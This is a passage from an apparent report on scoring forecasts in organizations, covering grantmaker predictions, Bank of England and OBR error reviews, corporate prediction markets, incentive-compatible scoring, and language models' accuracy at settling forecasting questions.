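About half of the predictions covered two years or less, and 13% covered four years or more. The longer ones were about as accurate as the shorter ones. Prieto thinks this is probably because investigators choose what to predict, and may avoid distant events that look too uncertain to forecast. When the organizers chose the questions, as in the Good Judgment Project, accuracy fell as the time range grew. On PredictionBook, a website where users write their own questions, longer-range forecasts scored better than shorter-range ones. The grantmaker's result therefore doesn't show that events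 four years away are as easy to predict as next year's.

Investigators also judge whether their own predictions came true, because they are the ones in contact with the grantee. They may interpret an ambiguous result in their own favor without noticing. The scored predictions are not a random sample either, since many of the 487 unscored ones were waiting for a renewal decision. If all 487 were no better than coin flips, with a Brier score of 0.25, the overall score would worsen from 0.217 to 0.230.

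Dashboards in the database show staff a calibration curve, with margins of error, for each investigator and each team. Prieto recommends that people follow their own curve where it differs from the organization's, because calibration varied a lot between individuals. Investigators were already well calibrated but poor at discrimination, and the dashboards gave them no feedback on discrimination in 2022 because they did not yet show Brier scores.

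### The Bank of England before and after 2024

A statistics agency publishes the outcomes of official economic forecasts, so the forecasters can't decide for themselves whether they were right. Their problem is working out why a forecast was wrong.

The Bank of England, which sets UK interest rates, has published inflation forecasts for decades. An early review by David Stockton, formerly of the US Federal Reserve, criticized its rate-setting committee for lacking systematic, quantitative analysis of its errors, according to Professional Adviser's *BoE review highlights weaknesses in forecasting ability*. The Bank's later evaluations looked at either long-run averages or recent misses. In 2024, after inflation had far exceeded the forecasts, Ben Bernanke reviewed the forecasting process and recommended that staff regularly identify large errors and their sources, especially errors not caused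 by surprises in the forecast's standard inputs.

The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) examines forecasts of inflation, economic growth, wages and unemployment made from 2015 to 2025, up to three years ahead. The typical error in one-year inflation forecasts rose from 0.6 percentage points in 2015–19 to 3.7 points in 2022–25.

Comparing the Bank with other forecasters shows how much of that increase was due to harder conditions. Over the decade, outside forecasters' errors in one-year inflation forecasts were about 10% larger than the Bank's, and a simple statistical model's were about 20% larger. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) also found that the Bank's inflation forecasts were accurate compared with common benchmarks. For unemployment, however, the simple model's one-year errors were about 20% smaller than the Bank's, and the Bank's forecasts had been too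 high on average since 2015.

Forecast scores also depend on the choice of outcome data, because the statistics agency revises its figures. For forecasts since August 2021, the Bank's estimates of current economic growth had a typical error of 0.5 points against the first published figures, but 1.4 points against the revised ones.

### Separating shocks, models and judgment

In August 2021 the Bank forecast that inflation would peak at 4.0% and then return to its 2% target. Instead it reached 10.8% in the last quarter of 2022, 8.2 points above the forecast for that quarter. Staff tried to divide the error by its causes:

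- **Surprises in the inputs.** The Bank takes energy prices and interest rates from financial markets. Its assumed gas price for the third quarter of 2022 was 77% too low, because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had driven prices up. When staff put the actual energy prices into a model, they accounted for about 4 points of the error.
- **Errors in the models.** Export prices around the world also rose more than expected. Under the Bank's usual assumptions this added almost 1 point to UK inflation. Staff think it really added about 2 more, because companies passed on their costs faster and more fully than in the past.
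- **Errors of judgment.** Staff and committee members adjust the models' results by hand. To see whether this helps, the Bank can compare its published forecasts with what its main model would have produced alone from similar inputs.

The 4 points attributed to energy prices may include some error that the old model would have made even with correct prices, because the Bank estimated the effect of those prices with a model it had improved after 2021.

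The test of judgment gave mixed results. Numbers above 1 mean that the model alone would have made larger errors than the Bank did:

| Model's error divided by the Bank's | One year ahead | Two years ahead | Three years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Economic growth | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Wage growth | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

The Bank's adjustments and specialized models greatly improved its one-year wage forecasts but did not improve its inflation forecasts. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the forecasters because it uses a 2025 version of the model, whose designers had already seen what happened in 2022.

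Surprises in the inputs explain much less of the later errors. Since mid-2021, the Bank's two-year forecasts have been too low by an average of nearly 2 percentage points for inflation and nearly 3 for wage growth. Kanngiesser and Willems looked for links between past errors and found that the Bank had underestimated how much rising wages push up prices. The committee's own adjustments for stubborn inflation reduced the errors on average, but not by enough. The evidence is still limited because only five three-year forecasts made since August 2021 had come due by the time of the evaluation.

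The Bank of England has since changed how its main model treats energy, assumed that interest rates affect the economy faster, and made more use of alternative scenarios. Its policymakers have also seen the findings. Its February *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) devoted a section to them, and the rate-setter Alan Taylor reproduced the breakdown of the 2022 error in a speech that June, *Central reservations*. But the Bank warns against concluding from the errors that its interest rate decisions were wrong given what it knew at the time. By the same reasoning, smaller errors in future wouldn't prove that it was setting rates better.

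### Yearly evaluations of the UK budget forecasts

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) makes the UK government's official economic and budget forecasts, and by law must assess their accuracy at least once a year. It must also base them on the government's stated policies, so a later tax cut would make even a good forecast look wrong.

The Office for Budget Responsibility's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) covers the 2024–25 financial year, when the government borrowed £152 billion. The OBR had predicted £85 billion in March 2023 and £87 billion in March 2024. Much of the gap came from higher inflation and interest rates, which raised spending on benefits and debt interest, and from the government's decision in autumn 2024 to spend more on public services.

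Where it can, the OBR divides each error into four parts. For tax and other revenue, in billions of pounds, the parts were:

| Why revenue differed from the forecast | March 2023 forecast | March 2024 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The economy differed from the forecast | +68 | +20 |
| The government changed its policies | −22 | +1 |
| Statisticians reclassified items | −1 | −1 |
| Remaining forecasting difference | −10 | −20 |
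| **Total** | **+35** | **0** |

The total error in the OBR's March 2024 forecast was close to zero only because two errors of £20 billion canceled out. The OBR uses one of these, the remaining difference, to decide which revenue models to repair. It was larger than in the previous year's forecast, although the total error was much smaller.

The OBR also forecast the economy, so the first row doesn't excuse it. In March 2023, a year after the invasion of Ukraine, it predicted inflation of 0.9% for 2024. The typical outside forecaster had predicted 2.4% a month earlier, and the actual figure was 2.5%. Energy prices were volatile, so the outsiders may have started from different assumptions. Still, most of them knew about the same shock and judged its lasting effects better.

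The OBR traced part of its error to its 2022 assumption that the indirect effects of expensive energy, such as workers demanding higher pay, would add 25% to the direct effects on prices. It later concluded that the true figure was about 50%. If higher fuel and energy bills directly raise prices by 4%, the old assumption adds another 1 percentage point and the new one adds 2.

The Office for Budget Responsibility has since changed that assumption and its wage equations, and cut its forecasts of alcohol and tobacco taxes after repeatedly overestimating them. It is also reviewing its forecast of the tax on insurance premiums, which has usually been too low. The new assumption will soon be tested, because energy prices rose sharply again in 2026, according to the summary of the October forecast in the office's *Headline news*.

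### Betting on company goals

Some companies have asked their employees to bet on business outcomes. In a simple prediction market, people use play money to trade a contract that pays 1 if an event happens and 0 if it does not. If the contract trades at 0.70, the market's forecast is a 70% chance that the event will happen.

Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied markets at Google, Ford and an anonymous company that their 2013 draft names as Koch Industries, which refines oil and makes chemicals and building materials. The companies ran them quite differently:

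| | Google | Ford | Koch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could trade | All employees | Staff in marketing, engineering and design | 58 invited employees |
| Main subjects | Quarterly company goals | Weekly car sales, and focus groups' reactions to new features | Commodity prices, the economy and politics |
| Average trades per person | 48 | 10 | 220 |
| Reward | $10,000 in prizes each quarter | A few $100 gift cards | Recognition for the best traders |

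Ford offered the best comparison with experts, because it employed people to forecast weekly sales. The average squared error of Ford's prediction market was 25% lower than theirs, so its typical error was about 13% smaller. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 10% of the time, so the result is promising but not conclusive.

The markets at Google and Koch also beat experts, but in a weaker test. The experts there were people the organizers asked to divide the possible outcomes into equally likely ranges or to name a middle value. Cowgill and Zitzewitz acknowledge that these people may have put less effort into the task than Ford's forecasters did.

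### Optimism and experience

Employees who traded in Google's prediction markets were too optimistic about outcomes that would be good for the company. Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008), in *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, found that new employees took the optimistic side more often, and that the bias was stronger on days when Google's share price rose. Members of a project's team and their friends made about 10% of the trades and also leaned toward optimism. Software engineers who had been at headquarters longer were less optimistic and made more profit. Ford's markets on new features were also too optimistic. When employees were divided about a feature, it apparently never won enough support from the focus group.

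The bias at Google had disappeared by the end of the period studied. Experienced traders bet against it and earned higher returns, which suggests that people learned. But traders who had done badly also tended to trade less afterwards, so the market could become more accurate even if some individuals never improved, just as a team can improve by replacing weak forecasters.

The organizer of Koch's prediction market wanted it to teach managers to think in probabilities and confront their mistakes. Its prices were well calibrated from the start, so we can't tell from them whether the managers learned anything.

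### Why companies dropped accurate markets

An economics blog reported that corporate prediction markets "work well". The economist Robin Hanson replied that this depended on what "worked" meant, since the companies had discontinued them (Information Transfer Economics, 2015). For *Have Corporate Prediction Markets Had Their Heyday?*, Wolfram (2015) interviewed several dozen executives about why such markets had not caught on. Managers often didn't trust them, and companies had become more interested in big data and social media.

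Google's experience suggests another reason. According to Schwartz (2024), the company abandoned its first attempt in 2011 and started a new prediction market, Gleangen, in 2020. Employees made plenty of predictions, but it was hard to turn them into something decision-makers could act on. Secrecy also limits what a market can cover. Google's original markets covered over 60% of its quarterly goals, but some projects were too confidential to include in a market open to everyone.

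### Accurate forecasts and better decisions

The three approaches differ greatly in cost and in how much evidence they produce:

| | Grant predictions | Official forecasts | Company markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Minutes per prediction | Specialist staff and software | Prizes, software and employees' time |
| Volume | Hundreds settled over several years | Four numbers each quarter at the Bank, and two full forecasts a year at the OBR | Over 1,300 markets at Koch alone |
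| Who settles them | Usually the person who made the prediction | A statistics agency | The company, from sales figures, public data or focus groups |
| What changed | Feedback and advice to staff | Models and assumptions | A few product and hiring plans |

The grantmaker's system is probably the easiest to copy. Even at five minutes each, the 2,850 predictions would have taken less than 240 hours to write. The Bank's system is at the other extreme. *Learning from forecast errors* (Abiry, Hurley and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper on its new evaluation software, has eight authors and describes a "substantial investment" by staff. That much work is easier to justify when the forecasts help set interest rates for a whole country.

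An organization with few settled forecasts can also train its forecasters on old cases. Muehlhauser cites an account of how Royal Dutch Shell trained its geologists by giving them files on past drilling sites, without the results, and having them estimate the chance of finding oil at each one. The geologists reportedly became well calibrated, unlike the planners of Norway's oil fields, who had to wait years for each outcome.

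The clearest examples of forecasts affecting decisions come from companies' internal prediction markets. Google failed for six quarters in a row to hire a senior executive for a new project, and its employees had bet heavily against success. After a senior executive joked about the bets at a company meeting, Google changed its plans for the team and the kind of candidate it wanted, and filled the job that quarter. Ford said in 2011 that it had decided against a built-in vacuum cleaner and a Ford-branded bike carrier because of trading in its market.

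Managers paid attention in these cases, but that doesn't show they made better decisions. Google might have changed its search after six failures even without the prediction market, and nobody knows how well Ford's vacuum cleaner would have sold.

Sales forecasts would allow a stronger test, because a carmaker uses them to decide how many parts to order and how many cars to build. It could use the market's forecasts to plan production of some randomly chosen models and its experts' forecasts to plan the rest. After a year, it could compare the cost of unsold cars and missed sales in each group. If the costs were the same, the more accurate forecasts would have made no practical difference.

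## How can scores be built into organizational review without distorting judgment?

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only when people want the best possible average score. If an organization ties a bonus, a prize or a project's approval to the score, people have another goal.

Suppose an analyst believes that a supplier has a 60% chance of delivering on time, and the company pays a bonus if the Brier score for that forecast is below 0.10:

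| Analyst's report | Score if the supplier delivers | Score if it does not | Expected score | Chance of the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0% |
| 75% | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.26 | 60% |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 60% |

The analyst can't win the bonus by honestly reporting 60%. Saying 100% wins it 60% of the time, even though its expected score is far worse than that of the honest forecast. Any forecast above 68% would win just as often at this threshold, but if the company required a score below 0.01, the analyst would have to say more than 90%.

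Averaging over many forecasts weakens the temptation to misstate probabilities but doesn't remove it. If the bonus requires an average score of 0.20 or better over 20 such forecasts, an analyst who reports honestly has about a 5% chance of earning it, while one who says 75% every time has about a 13% chance.

A prize for the best score also gives forecasters a reason to misreport their beliefs. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) describes an event with a true probability of 50%. Alice says 50%, Bob says 90% and Charlie says 10%. Alice is the best forecaster by far but can't win, because Bob has the best score if the event happens and Charlie has it if it doesn't. Alice could win half the time by saying 100%. If the true probability were 60% and Alice knew it, saying 60% would still never win, while saying 100% would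 win 60% of the time.

In real contests, some people tailor their forecasts to beat their rivals. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) quotes Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 Kaggle contest to predict college basketball games. Landgraf modeled both the games and the other contestants' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. An employee who did the same would spend working hours predicting colleagues' forecasts instead of events.

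### Paying for accuracy without rewarding exaggeration

MacKay concludes that a forecaster's bonus must be proportional to the score. If the company pays $1,000 × (1 − Brier score) for the supplier forecast, an analyst who believes the probability is 60% expects $760 from saying 60% and $600 from saying 100%.

Proportional bonuses barely differ between people. Colleagues with average scores of 0.18 and 0.21 would receive $820 and $790. The company could multiply the stakes by 100, but then luck alone could easily raise or lower someone's pay by $8,000 after 20 forecasts. Employees who dislike that risk could reduce it by moving their forecasts toward 50%, which would also distort the forecasts.

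If there has to be a single prize, chance must help to decide who gets it. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no other kind of contest can always make honesty strictly the best strategy. They propose a lottery in which better forecasts earn better odds. With n contestants, and S standing for 1 minus the squared gap between forecast and outcome, each contestant's chance of winning is:

Chance = 1/n + (1/n) × (S − average S of the other contestants)

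In Alice's contest, this gives her a 39% chance of winning and the other two about 31% each. Reporting 100% would cut her chance to 30%, so she does better by reporting honestly. But the best forecaster still loses about three times in five.

With many unrelated events, the organizer can hold a lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most. The best forecaster becomes almost certain to win as the number of events grows, but this can take a very large number. According to a formula from Frongillo and colleagues, about 20,000 questions are enough with eight contestants to guarantee, with 90% confidence, a winner within 0.1 of the best expected Brier score. If everyone could be trusted to be honest, picking the best score would give the same guarantee after fewer than 900. Real contests may need fewer questions, since these figures allow for the worst case. Frongillo and colleagues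 also designed a rule that needs far fewer questions and makes large exaggerations a losing strategy, though it tolerates small ones.

These methods could work for a forecasting contest with a modest prize. It is hard to imagine employees accepting a promotion decided by lottery.

### Tricks that a better scoring rule can't stop

People can also improve their scores by choosing what to forecast, so someone else should pick at least some of the questions. A colleague should check the rest for forecasts worded so that they can't be proved wrong, such as "The new system will deliver significant benefits".

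Copying is harder to object to, because the copied forecast may be excellent. In MacKay's football contest, a head of department who took probabilities from bookmakers' odds came second. But a company that already has the odds learns nothing from an employee who repeats them. The company can prevent copying within a team by collecting everyone's forecasts before they see each other's. People can still copy a public market, so the company should compare their forecasts with the market price wherever one exists.

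Project sponsors have a stronger motive to distort their forecasts, because a high forecast may win approval. Suppose a sponsor believes a project has a 50% chance of meeting its target, and the board wants at least 70%. Under the proportional bonus, saying 70% costs the sponsor an expected $40. No plausible bonus for accuracy would outweigh the value of approval to the sponsor, so the board needs a second forecast from someone who gains nothing from the decision.

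If the board approves the projects with the highest forecasts, even honest sponsors will look too optimistic on average, because projects whose forecasts are too high by accident are more likely to be approved. A reviewer who finds that approved projects fall short of their forecasts should compare the results with the independent forecasts before concluding that sponsors exaggerated.

Finally, forecasters can influence the outcomes they predict. An engineer who gives a 10% chance of meeting a deadline gets a score of 0.01 if the team misses it and 0.81 if the team meets it. Few people would sabotage a project for a better score, but some might choose not to work the last weekend before the deadline. It is probably more common for a manager who promised a launch by June to release a product that isn't ready. When forecasters can influence the outcome, organizations should leave their forecasts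 out of anything that affects pay, but can still use them for planning.

### Judging people by process or by results

Having to explain their decisions puts pressure on people, as bonuses do. In an interview with Beck (2017), Tetlock said that accountability nearly always affects how people make decisions, but not always for the better. One danger is that people will adopt the views of whoever is judging them.

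Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, examined what forecasters should be held accountable for. Earlier laboratory studies had mostly found that judging people by outcomes made them think less carefully and stick with failing plans, but those studies usually lasted a single session. This experiment ran for ten months, in the fourth year of the Good Judgment Project.

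The researchers gave 1,850 volunteers a 90-minute online course and randomly assigned them to three groups, which faced the same 137 questions about world events:

- **Outcome.** The project judged these volunteers only by accuracy. They received Brier scores as questions closed and could see how they ranked.
- **Process.** These volunteers received a monthly score out of 100. Half came from habits that had gone with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts and linking to sources. The other half came from trained forecasters' ratings of their written explanations.
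- **Both.** The project gave accuracy and process equal weight.

Chang and colleagues averaged each group's forecasts on each question and scored the result. They also recorded how often people who read the volunteers' explanations changed their own forecasts. On the 0–1 Brier scale, the results were:

| Judged by | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Readings that led to a changed forecast |
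|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.14 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.15 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.17 | 10.6% |

The process group was the least accurate and the most persuasive. Readers who changed their forecasts improved about equally, whichever group had written the explanation.

For individuals, the difference in accuracy was much smaller. Volunteers judged by process scored about 0.009 worse than those judged by outcome, and a second measure of accuracy showed no clear difference. The gap appeared only on later questions, which is consistent with the outcome group learning from its results. Volunteers judged by both were about as accurate as those judged by outcome alone.

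Part of the outcome group's advantage may have come from information rather than pressure. The process group could see how events turned out but didn't receive Brier scores until the season ended. Process scores also rewarded activity, such as clicking on news stories, and different guidelines might have worked better. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they could test only one version of each system.

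They also compared volunteers judged by outcome with volunteers who answered to nobody, whose average forecast scored 0.21. The second group did much worse, but this is weak evidence that accountability helps, because its members had joined after reading about the project in the press, had passed fewer entry requirements and had received no training.

For staff appraisal, the experiment supports judging people on both accuracy and reasoning when their job produces many forecasts that can be checked within months. People judged only on their reasoning had little incentive to notice that a recommended method wasn't working. Compared with judging accuracy alone, judging both reduced accuracy little or not at all and produced explanations that colleagues were more willing to use.

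The result shouldn't be applied to jobs with a few large decisions and slow outcomes, because the volunteers had more than a hundred chances to learn and no salary at stake. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a doctoral thesis that Tetlock supervised, found that accountability generally did not help on politically charged tasks or those dominated by chance, and sometimes made performance worse. An executive who makes two acquisitions a year is closer to those conditions, so the appraisal has to rest mainly on how the executive made the decisions.

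### A review procedure for a team of eight

Suppose a planning team of eight people wants to keep score. It can afford 150 forecasts a year, and decides to ask 50 questions and get three forecasts on each. It could proceed as follows:

1. **Choose which decisions get forecasts.** The team sets a rule in advance, such as every purchase above $250,000 and every new supplier. Otherwise people will record forecasts only for the projects they feel good about. Large decisions get several component forecasts, but the team spreads its 50 questions over as many unrelated decisions as it can.
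2. **Write the questions.** Each has an event, a threshold, a deadline and a named source that will provide the answer. It also has a rule for what happens if the source is missing or the project is canceled. A colleague who wasn't involved tries to think of an outcome that people could argue about.
3. **Collect independent estimates.** The sponsor and two colleagues with no stake in the decision each submit a probability and a sentence or two of reasons, before any discussion and without seeing the others' numbers. After the discussion, the team also notes the probability it used for the decision.
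4. **Store everything in the decision record.** People can add a new forecast when news arrives, but nobody can overwrite an old one.
5. **Have someone else settle the questions.** This could be an assistant or a member of another team. The settler should see the question and the evidence but not the forecasts, so that nobody's reputation affects a close call.
6. **Score each quarter.** About a dozen questions will have settled, which is too few to interpret. The quarterly round is for finding overdue questions and showing people their misses while they still remember their reasons.
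7. **Discuss patterns once a year.** The team looks at its calibration curve, compares types of question, and chooses one or two things to change. It doesn't discuss individual scores unless their owners bring them up.

After a year each member has made about 19 forecasts. The team has 150 altogether, but three people forecasting the same event tend to be right or wrong together. If their results on a question correlate at 0.7, the 150 forecasts carry about as much information as 62 unrelated ones. That limits what the team can conclude:

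| Question | What one year of data can show |
|---|---|
| Is the team overconfident? | Yes, if its average confidence exceeds its accuracy by about 11 percentage points or more |
| Does its average forecast beat the base rate? | Yes, if its Brier score is better by about 0.06 |
| Has it improved since last year? | Only if its Brier score fell by about 0.09 and the questions were equally hard |
| Is a particular member overconfident? | Only if the errors are gross |
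| Is one member better than another? | Almost nothing, because two members typically share only five questions |

(The second row assumes that the team's forecasts typically differ from the base rate by 20 points, and the third that scores on single forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.25.)

The team could instead have all eight members answer the same 19 questions, which would make it possible to compare them. Two people who typically disagree by 10 points would still need a gap of about 0.05 in their scores. But everything the team learned about itself would depend on only 19 outcomes, so 50 questions are better for a team that mainly wants to improve its forecasts.

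### Three uses that need different evidence

The least demanding use of scores is private learning. If a member gave each of six suppliers a 90% chance of delivering on time and five delivered late, it makes sense for the member to be more cautious at once. A wrong conclusion would do little harm, and the next 20 forecasts would help correct it. This use is also the least likely to distort judgment, because nobody gains by cheating on a score that only they can see.

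Weighting or recalibrating advice requires more care, because the team is changing a number that someone will act on. It should first check that any pattern it has found also holds on forecasts that weren't used to find it. For example, if its 80% forecasts came true 60% of the time in the first two years, it could calculate corrected forecasts in the third year without using them, then start using them if they score better than the originals. It should give everyone equal weight until there is convincing evidence that some members forecast better than others. It should also tell people that it is correcting their forecasts, and watch for anyone who starts exaggerating to compensate.

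Scores should affect pay or promotion only if each person has made several hundred forecasts, colleagues have answered the same questions, and the forecasters could neither influence the outcomes nor decide how the questions were resolved. At 19 forecasts a year, a member of this team would need about 21 years to make 400. Most managers can't meet this standard, though some traders, weather forecasters and sales planners could.

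Employers can reasonably expect forecasters to record forecasts on time, give reasons and discuss their misses, and can consider in reviews whether they do. People can fake these process measures, but they don't have to misstate a probability to do so.

### Can language models do the clerical work?

Settling questions is one of the main burdens. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* that careful settlement took an average of 13 minutes per question, even with AI help, and up to 55 minutes for the hardest. At that average, the team of eight would need a manageable 11 hours or so a year for its 50 questions, while a company with 5,000 questions would need more than 1,000 hours.

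Bosse and colleagues at FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasting, had AI agents with web access write questions from news articles and company analyses. Other agents graded each question for quality, clarity and whether an agent could settle it, and the system kept only those with top marks. Of 14,073 drafts, 1,499 survived. Outside forecasters who reviewed a sample rejected about 8% as flawed and another 17% as trivial or uninteresting.

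Several months later, three copies of an agent running Google's Gemini 3 Pro settled the questions, and one running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 stepped in when they disagreed. An expert checked 100 of the results by hand and found four errors. Two were wrong answers, and two were questions that the system should have canceled because the necessary data were unavailable. Given the sample size, the true error rate could be from about 2% to 10%.

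The agents struggled most when nothing had happened. If no article reports an attack on a major country, there was no attack. But the US Treasury may add five names to a sanctions list without any article reporting it, and the only way to find out is to search the list. Many workplace questions are like the second case, such as whether a supplier missed a delivery date.

Other studies found higher error rates:

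| System | Questions | Settled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 agents | News, policy and business | About 95% |
| GPT-4o | A public betting site | 89% |
| Three different models voting | A regulated US betting exchange | 83% |
| The same three models after a debate | The same questions | About 76% |
| People | Another sample from betting markets | 98% |

The second and last rows come from the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), and the third and fourth from Kota's *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026). The samples differ, so the table isn't a fair ranking of the systems. Newer models will probably make fewer errors than any of these.

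Kota gave all three models the same search results for 1,189 questions. Debate made them worse because models adopted wrong answers that others had given confidently. Accuracy was above 92% for questions about sports and finance but below 67% for questions about companies, which are the closest to what an employer would ask.

Kota found that when all three models agreed with high confidence, which happened on 47% of the questions, they were right 98% of the time. An organization could accept those answers and send the rest to a person.

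The instructions for settling questions matter too. Under the prompt in *CruxBench* (2026), the model must count only events within the stated dates, rely on explicit evidence, and leave a question unsettled if the sources conflict or the criteria are unclear. These are good rules for people who settle questions as well. By contrast, Bosse and colleagues' Gemini agents would not have canceled any questions on their own.

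Even a few errors in settling questions can distort the scores of confident forecasters. Suppose the settler records the wrong answer to 2% of yes-or-no questions. Someone whose 99% forecasts miss 1% of the time will appear to miss 3% of the time. If 17% of the recorded answers are wrong, a perfectly calibrated forecaster's 90% forecasts will appear to be right only 76% of the time, and the forecaster might be sent to overconfidence training unnecessarily. A person should therefore check every confident miss before it counts against anyone, along with a random sample of the other answers.

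Language models can also search old memos for forecasts that nobody entered in the database, though the evidence is thin and comes from older models. In *evaluating what 2026 looks like so far* (2025), OpenAI's o3-mini listed 29 predictions from an imagined history of the near future, and the author considered 23 of them valid. The author had found 33 by hand. The model missed some, merged others and added a 2030 deadline to one that had none, but it also found two that the author had missed. In a smaller test, reported in Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, a model found 10 of the 14 predictions that human readers had identified in a newspaper article by Isaac Asimov, and gave the same verdict as the readers on seven of those ten.

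A model can draft a list of forecasts from a board paper, but the paper's author should confirm each one before the outcome is known. An author who first sees the list afterwards will be tempted to say that the model misunderstood the paper.

Companies can also have models turn old documents into practice questions, but they need to check that the questions don't reveal the answers. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), over 40% of the selected questions did so before the leaks were removed, and only 7% of all the generated questions were kept. *FutureSim* (2026) got 330 good questions from more than 10,000 news articles, so a company with a few hundred memos should expect only a small number.

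### What managers and analysts object to

The most common complaint will probably be about time. Suppose a team of eight spends 20 minutes writing each question, 10 minutes on each forecast and 13 minutes settling each question, and holds a two-hour annual meeting. That comes to about 69 hours a year, or roughly one working day per person. The time is justified for forecasts about purchases worth millions, but not for forecasts that nobody will act on. If that is too much time, the team should ask fewer questions rather than write them carelessly.

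Analysts often object that a number such as 70% suggests more precision than they have. They can round to the nearest 10 points, which raises the expected Brier score by at most 0.0025. Saying "likely" instead leaves the estimate just as uncertain and hides what the analyst meant. The objection has some force when a reader takes 70% for the output of a scientific model. Printing the team's past results beside the number would help, for example "events we gave 70% have happened 58% of the time".

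Fear of blame is harder to address because it is often justified. In *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) point out that critics blame intelligence agencies both for threats they miss and for false alarms, even when nobody could have predicted the event. They recommend that political opponents agree beforehand on how to measure accuracy. A company can do the same on a small scale by deciding in January how it will judge the year's forecasts.

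A written forecast of 10% also gives an analyst some protection if the event happens, because the analyst said it could. But this works only if managers accept that about one in ten events given a 10% chance should happen. If managers reprimand the first person to record an honest miss, everyone else will learn to write forecasts that can't fail. A promise not to punish honest misses would be more believable if individual scores stayed private for the first year or two and managers published their own misses first. Organizations are unlikely to get the rules right at once. According to the National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011), the problem of designing incentives that encourage the right behavior is still far from solved.

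Lawyers may worry that written forecasts will have to be disclosed. In a US lawsuit, the other side can usually demand relevant internal documents, and public bodies may have to hand theirs to an inquiry. A note that gave a 15% chance of a battery fire would look terrible if the company had then done nothing, but it could help the company if it also listed the precautions that followed. Avoiding numbers gives little protection, because emails that say "I'm really worried about the battery" can be disclosed too.

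Some forecasts, such as the estimated chance of losing a pending lawsuit, carry more legal risk than they are worth. Before it starts recording forecasts, an organization should ask its lawyers which subjects to leave out, who may see the records and how long to keep them. It should then follow those rules consistently, because destroying records after a dispute has begun can do more harm than their contents would.
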